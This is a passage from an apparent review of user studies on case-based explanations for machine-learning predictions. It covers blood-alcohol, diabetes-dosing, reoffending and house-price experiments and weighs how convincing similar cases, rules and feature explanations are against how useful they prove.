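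Later evidence is mixed. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) summarises a study by Doyle and colleagues that covered three tasks. People favoured the cases chosen with expert curves when the task was to decide whether to admit or discharge patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not when it involved blood alcohol or an online clinic. Doyle and colleagues suggested that bronchiolitis is more complex, so it is harder to tell whether a difference between two patients favours admission or discharge. For blood alcohol, most people already know that someone who drank more is more likely to be over the limit.

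Choosing cases near the boundary is also risky, because errors in the data are most likely to appear there. If a faulty breathalyser recorded someone as over the limit after two units, that person would look like the strongest precedent for everyone who drank more. Cummins and Bridge point out that their method is especially prone to this because it picks the most extreme case that qualifies. The expert's curves reduce the risk by giving lower scores to very distant cases.

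The chosen case may also not be one of the neighbours the program used to classify. Cummins and Bridge say their aim is to justify the output, and they consider the loss of faithfulness minor. But a user who sees only the man with 7 units can't check how the program reached its answer, and may not realise that the nearest neighbours were split between classes. A program could show the neighbours it used and label the additional case as an argument for the output.

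### The nearest case of another class

Another option is to show the nearest unlike neighbour, the stored case of a different class that is most similar to the input. Together with the nearest case of the same class, it gives the user a rough idea of where the boundary lies. It is a real case, unlike a counterfactual, so it may differ from the input in ways that have nothing to do with the class.

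Gates and colleagues expected this to improve explanations. They recruited 110 people, of whom 89 correctly completed 12 trials each. In every trial, a program predicted from five features whether someone leaving a pub was over the limit, and then showed one of four displays:

- the nearest case alone
- the nearest case with a table of similarities and differences
- the nearest case with the same information as text
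- the nearest case over the limit and the nearest case under it

Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation was good for assessing the program's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the program's future decisions. The display with two opposing cases did worst. On average, it scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the display with the table on all three questions, and about 0.3 points lower than the nearest case alone on convincingness and trust. Adding the table or the text to the nearest case made no significant difference, so people seemed able to judge the similarity for themselves.

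Some participants typed in all the features at once, while others answered questions the program chose to narrow the search. This difference also had no significant effect on the ratings. Gates and colleagues had expected people who could follow the search to rate the explanations higher.

Opposing cases may still be helpful despite their low ratings. About half of the program's predictions in the experiment were wrong, and the participants didn't know this. A similar person with the opposite result is a good reason to doubt a prediction, so lower trust was often appropriate. Whether the prediction was correct affected all three ratings, but Gates and colleagues could not definitively establish that wrong predictions lowered them, and they did not ask participants to identify the errors. Doyle and colleagues had found that the nearest unlike neighbour was useful when people thought a recommendation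 was incorrect, though it had little effect overall.

### Features for and against the output

Two people can also share a feature that counts against the output. Suppose the new driver and the stored driver both ate a full meal and both were over the limit. The shared meal makes the two cases look more alike, but it is evidence against the output because a meal slows the absorption of alcohol. McSherry's program ProCon therefore shows the user which features support the conclusion and which oppose it.

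ProCon works this out with a probabilistic model that treats the features as independent within each class and is based on the whole training set. Nugent and Cunningham report Sørmo and Cassens's objection that the program may miss the effects of features that work together. ProCon would find no evidence in either feature in Latourrette's example, where two features matter only in combination.

Nugent and Cunningham instead fit a linear model around each input and use it to describe the effects of the input's differences from a stored example. In one case, a neural network predicted a blood alcohol level of 26 for a man who had drunk 9.9 units in 200 minutes. The stored example was a man who had drunk 9.6 units in 270 minutes and had a measured level of 21. The program's explanation was that the longer time and smaller amount both lowered the second man's level, which accounts for the gap.

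In another example, neither man had drunk any alcohol. The program listed the amount of alcohol as the only important feature and left out the men's differences in weight and in how long they had been at the pub. A model of the whole training set would probably have treated weight as relevant here too. But local models can also puzzle users. The program treated a 5-kilogram weight difference as significant for one man and ignored a 9-kilogram difference for another. Nugent and Cunningham considered the explanations convincing but did not test them on users in that paper.

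*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) reports a preliminary test of a similar system, in which warnings about uncertain predictions seemed to damage users' confidence. This is a drawback if the aim is to make people accept the system, but if the uncertain predictions are wrong more often, a warning should lower people's confidence in them.

Cunningham and Nugent (2009) argue in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that users may need more information than the similar cases themselves. A program finds these cases using knowledge of the subject that the user may not have, so the user may not see why a case is relevant. The bronchiolitis system in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (2006) supports its advice with earlier patients' cases, a text about the relevant aspects of those cases, and an estimate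 of its confidence.

### Cases, rules and fairness

In most experiments with people, the explanations closest to decision-tree paths are rules, since both list conditions that lead to an output. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, compared rules with cases. Participants saw predictions about whether drinkers were over the limit, each with a similar case, a rule or no explanation, and rated how convincing each prediction was. They rated predictions significantly more convincing with cases than with rules.

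Two later experiments on fairness seem to point the other way. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, gave people fictional stories in which a computer turned down a loan or a promotion, raised an insurance premium, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account. Each decision came with one of four explanations:

- the influence of each feature
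- the changes that would have altered the decision
- a similar earlier case
- statistics about groups the person belonged to

Dodge quotes results showing that people who saw several kinds of explanation judged the process less fair and the decision less appropriate when they were given a similar case than when they were told what changes would have altered the decision. When participants saw only one kind of explanation, differences between the scenarios hid any effect of the explanation. People may therefore object to a similar case mainly after seeing other kinds of explanation.

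*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same four kinds of explanation with a real model instead of fictional decisions. The model predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with about 67 percent accuracy. More than 160 people recruited online judged how fair its decisions were. They rated the case-based explanations as the least fair, and some complained that these gave little information about how the program reached its conclusion. The complaint was reasonable, because the model was a logistic regression that did not use similar cases to decide.

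Others thought the evidence was too weak. One participant objected that the program had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom only slightly more than half had reoffended. If 12 of the 22 had reoffended, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. The true rate for such people could easily be below half, so a low fairness rating was a sensible response.

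Dodge and colleagues also deliberately included defendants for whom changing only their race would have changed the prediction. An explanation that lists decisive changes shows this directly, while a count of identical people gives only indirect evidence of it, through a percentage close to half. A user checking whether a decision was discriminatory therefore needs more than similar cases, even if every case is genuine.

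### Do people understand the program better?

People may like an explanation without being able to use it. Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *LEAFAGE*, tested both with a program that classified houses as high or low in value. They showed 86 people predictions for 40 houses, with no explanation, feature scores, similar houses from both classes, or scores and houses together. The participants rated the explanations, and also predicted the program's output for another house similar to the first:

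| Explanation | "I understand how the prediction was made" (1 to 5) | Average score for predicting the program's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature scores | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 8.56 |

With feature scores, people believed they understood the program better than with no explanation, but predicted its outputs significantly worse. Participants said it was hard to tell what value of a feature would change the prediction. Explanations that showed similar houses got higher ratings than feature scores, but they improved people's predictions only slightly over no explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that their test was too easy to reveal a benefit.

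These participants saw houses from both classes and rated the display highly, unlike those in the pub experiment. The two results don't directly conflict, because Adhikari and colleagues did not test a display with houses from only one class. Some of their participants complained about the amount of information, two tables of five houses each.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples directly. They asked healthy people to imagine having diabetes and to choose a dose of insulin with a program's advice. A rule gave the threshold at which the program would have advised something else. The examples were two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had.

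In the first experiment, 45 people saw 18 situations with the program's advice and either a rule, examples or no explanation. They then predicted the advice for 30 new situations and named which of three factors decided it. People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor, while examples made no difference. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice.

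The advantage for rules is smaller than it seems, because each rule stated the decisive factor, while people given examples had to work it out by comparing situations. The test also favoured rules because the program it used did follow rules. A nearest-neighbour classifier may have no single decisive factor, and an explanation that gave one would then be misleading.

People given rules also said they understood the program better than people given no explanation did. But across all participants, self-rated understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007) and only a weak, non-significant one with naming the right factor (0.19). A developer could not have learned how well users could predict the program's advice just by asking them whether they understood it.

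Cummins and Bridge suggest that people could learn how each feature affects the output by seeing enough cases near the boundary. The diabetes experiment used examples from either side of the boundary, but 18 situations were not enough for people to learn this. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that a longer learning phase might have changed the result for examples.

### Following wrong advice

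For their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues recruited another 45 people and made the program wrong a third of the time. For example, the correct rules called for more insulin above 26 degrees, but the program applied this rule only above 31. On a 28-degree day, a rule explanation could state the program's threshold accurately and still support the wrong dose. During the first 18 situations, participants learned whether each decision had been correct, so they could notice such errors.

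In the 30 situations that followed, people given rules or examples followed the program's advice significantly more often than people given no explanations, whether or not the advice was correct. The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups.

An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose 20 of 30 pieces of advice are correct and there are only two possible doses:

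| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 14 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 19 | 14 + 5 = 19 |
| With explanations | 16 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 23 | 16 + 3 = 19 |

If explanations persuade a person to follow four more pieces of advice, two right and two wrong, the extra correct decisions and the extra mistakes cancel out. A useful explanation would increase correct decisions and reduce mistakes. Researchers can detect this only if they report the two numbers separately.

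Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in decisions. On average, decisions did improve slightly with explanations, most of all with examples. People in all groups also tended to overestimate the program's accuracy, estimating it at 75 percent on average when it was 67 percent.

Examples can change how people see errors even when there is no advice to follow. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, on a twin system that shows similar training cases for a neural network's outputs. When participants saw these examples, they judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct. Trust fell once the network's error rate passed about 4 percent. Gates and colleagues summarise another study, by Kenny, Keane and colleagues, in which explanations mainly affected how the 184 participants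 understood misclassifications.

Examples can help a developer see why a mistake happened, as with the 6 that a network classified as a 0. But someone who relies on the network to read postcodes needs to notice its mistakes, which could be harder when the examples make them look reasonable.

### How much to show

A long path can impress people. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which people relied too much on the system when an explanation had too many factors, and too much on themselves when it had too few.

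A physician who saw the full path of 40 tests in the thyroid example described earlier might conclude that the program had been thorough, although five or six features were a sufficient reason for the decision. The shorter reason is easier to check against the patient's record, but a physician might dismiss it as too simple. A developer would have to test both versions, with correct and incorrect outputs, to find out which leads to better decisions.

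The kind of question a rule answers may also matter. Van der Waa and colleagues also cite work by Lim and colleagues, who found that rules helped people understand a program more when they explained why it did something than when they explained why it did not do something else. The rules in the diabetes experiments explained why the program did not give different advice, by stating the condition under which it would have. A decision-tree path explains why the program gave its output, so people might learn more from it than from those rules.

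Long lists of features cause similar problems for cases. Cummins and Bridge noticed that an expert struggled to judge explanation cases with 14 features. Leaving out the less important features would make the cases easier to read, but they warn that users might suspect the system of hiding something.

### Why the results conflict

Cunningham and colleagues, Cummins and Bridge, and Gates and colleagues asked how convincing people found cases, while Adhikari and colleagues and van der Waa and colleagues also tested what people could do with them. People found the cases convincing, but the tests showed no significant benefit from them. Both findings can be true, because a person can find a case convincing without learning anything from it that helps with the next decision.

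User tests of any kind were also rare for a long time. Keane and Kenny's survey of twin systems found fewer than five papers with adequate tests. As a result, the favourable findings come largely from a few research groups and often from the same blood-alcohol task.

Estimating blood alcohol suits explanation by similar cases unusually well. The level depends on a few physical quantities whose effects people roughly understand, so they can judge whether another drinker is a fair comparison. Predicting reoffending is closer to Leake's example of car accidents, where chance makes a similar case weak evidence. People may also think it wrong in principle to judge someone by what others did, however accurate the prediction. Participants in the study by Binns and colleagues raised concerns about generalisation and dignity, which don't arise in estimating blood alcohol.

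The participants also differed. About 90 percent of those in Gates and colleagues' pub experiment had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Van der Waa and colleagues wanted people without experience of diabetes, so that prior knowledge would not affect the results. Real patients might have recognised bad advice more often, with or without an explanation.

Experts can use cases in ways that lay people can't. Cummins and Bridge describe an epidemiologist who took into account which measurements in a case were unreliable. Gates and colleagues asked participants to judge a night at the pub, which required no expert knowledge. They think experts in a more demanding field might learn more from a nearest unlike neighbour, since they could use it to work out where the decision boundary lies.

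It is also unclear how well the opinions of a few experts represent those of ordinary users. In *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, Walsh, Doyle and colleagues note that developers can easily have one or two clinical experts test a prototype, while testing it on many different clinicians is expensive. They call it an untested assumption that the larger group would better reflect real users. The most informative test of a system that advises physicians would use the physicians who will work with it, include cases in which its advice is wrong, and count how often they notice.
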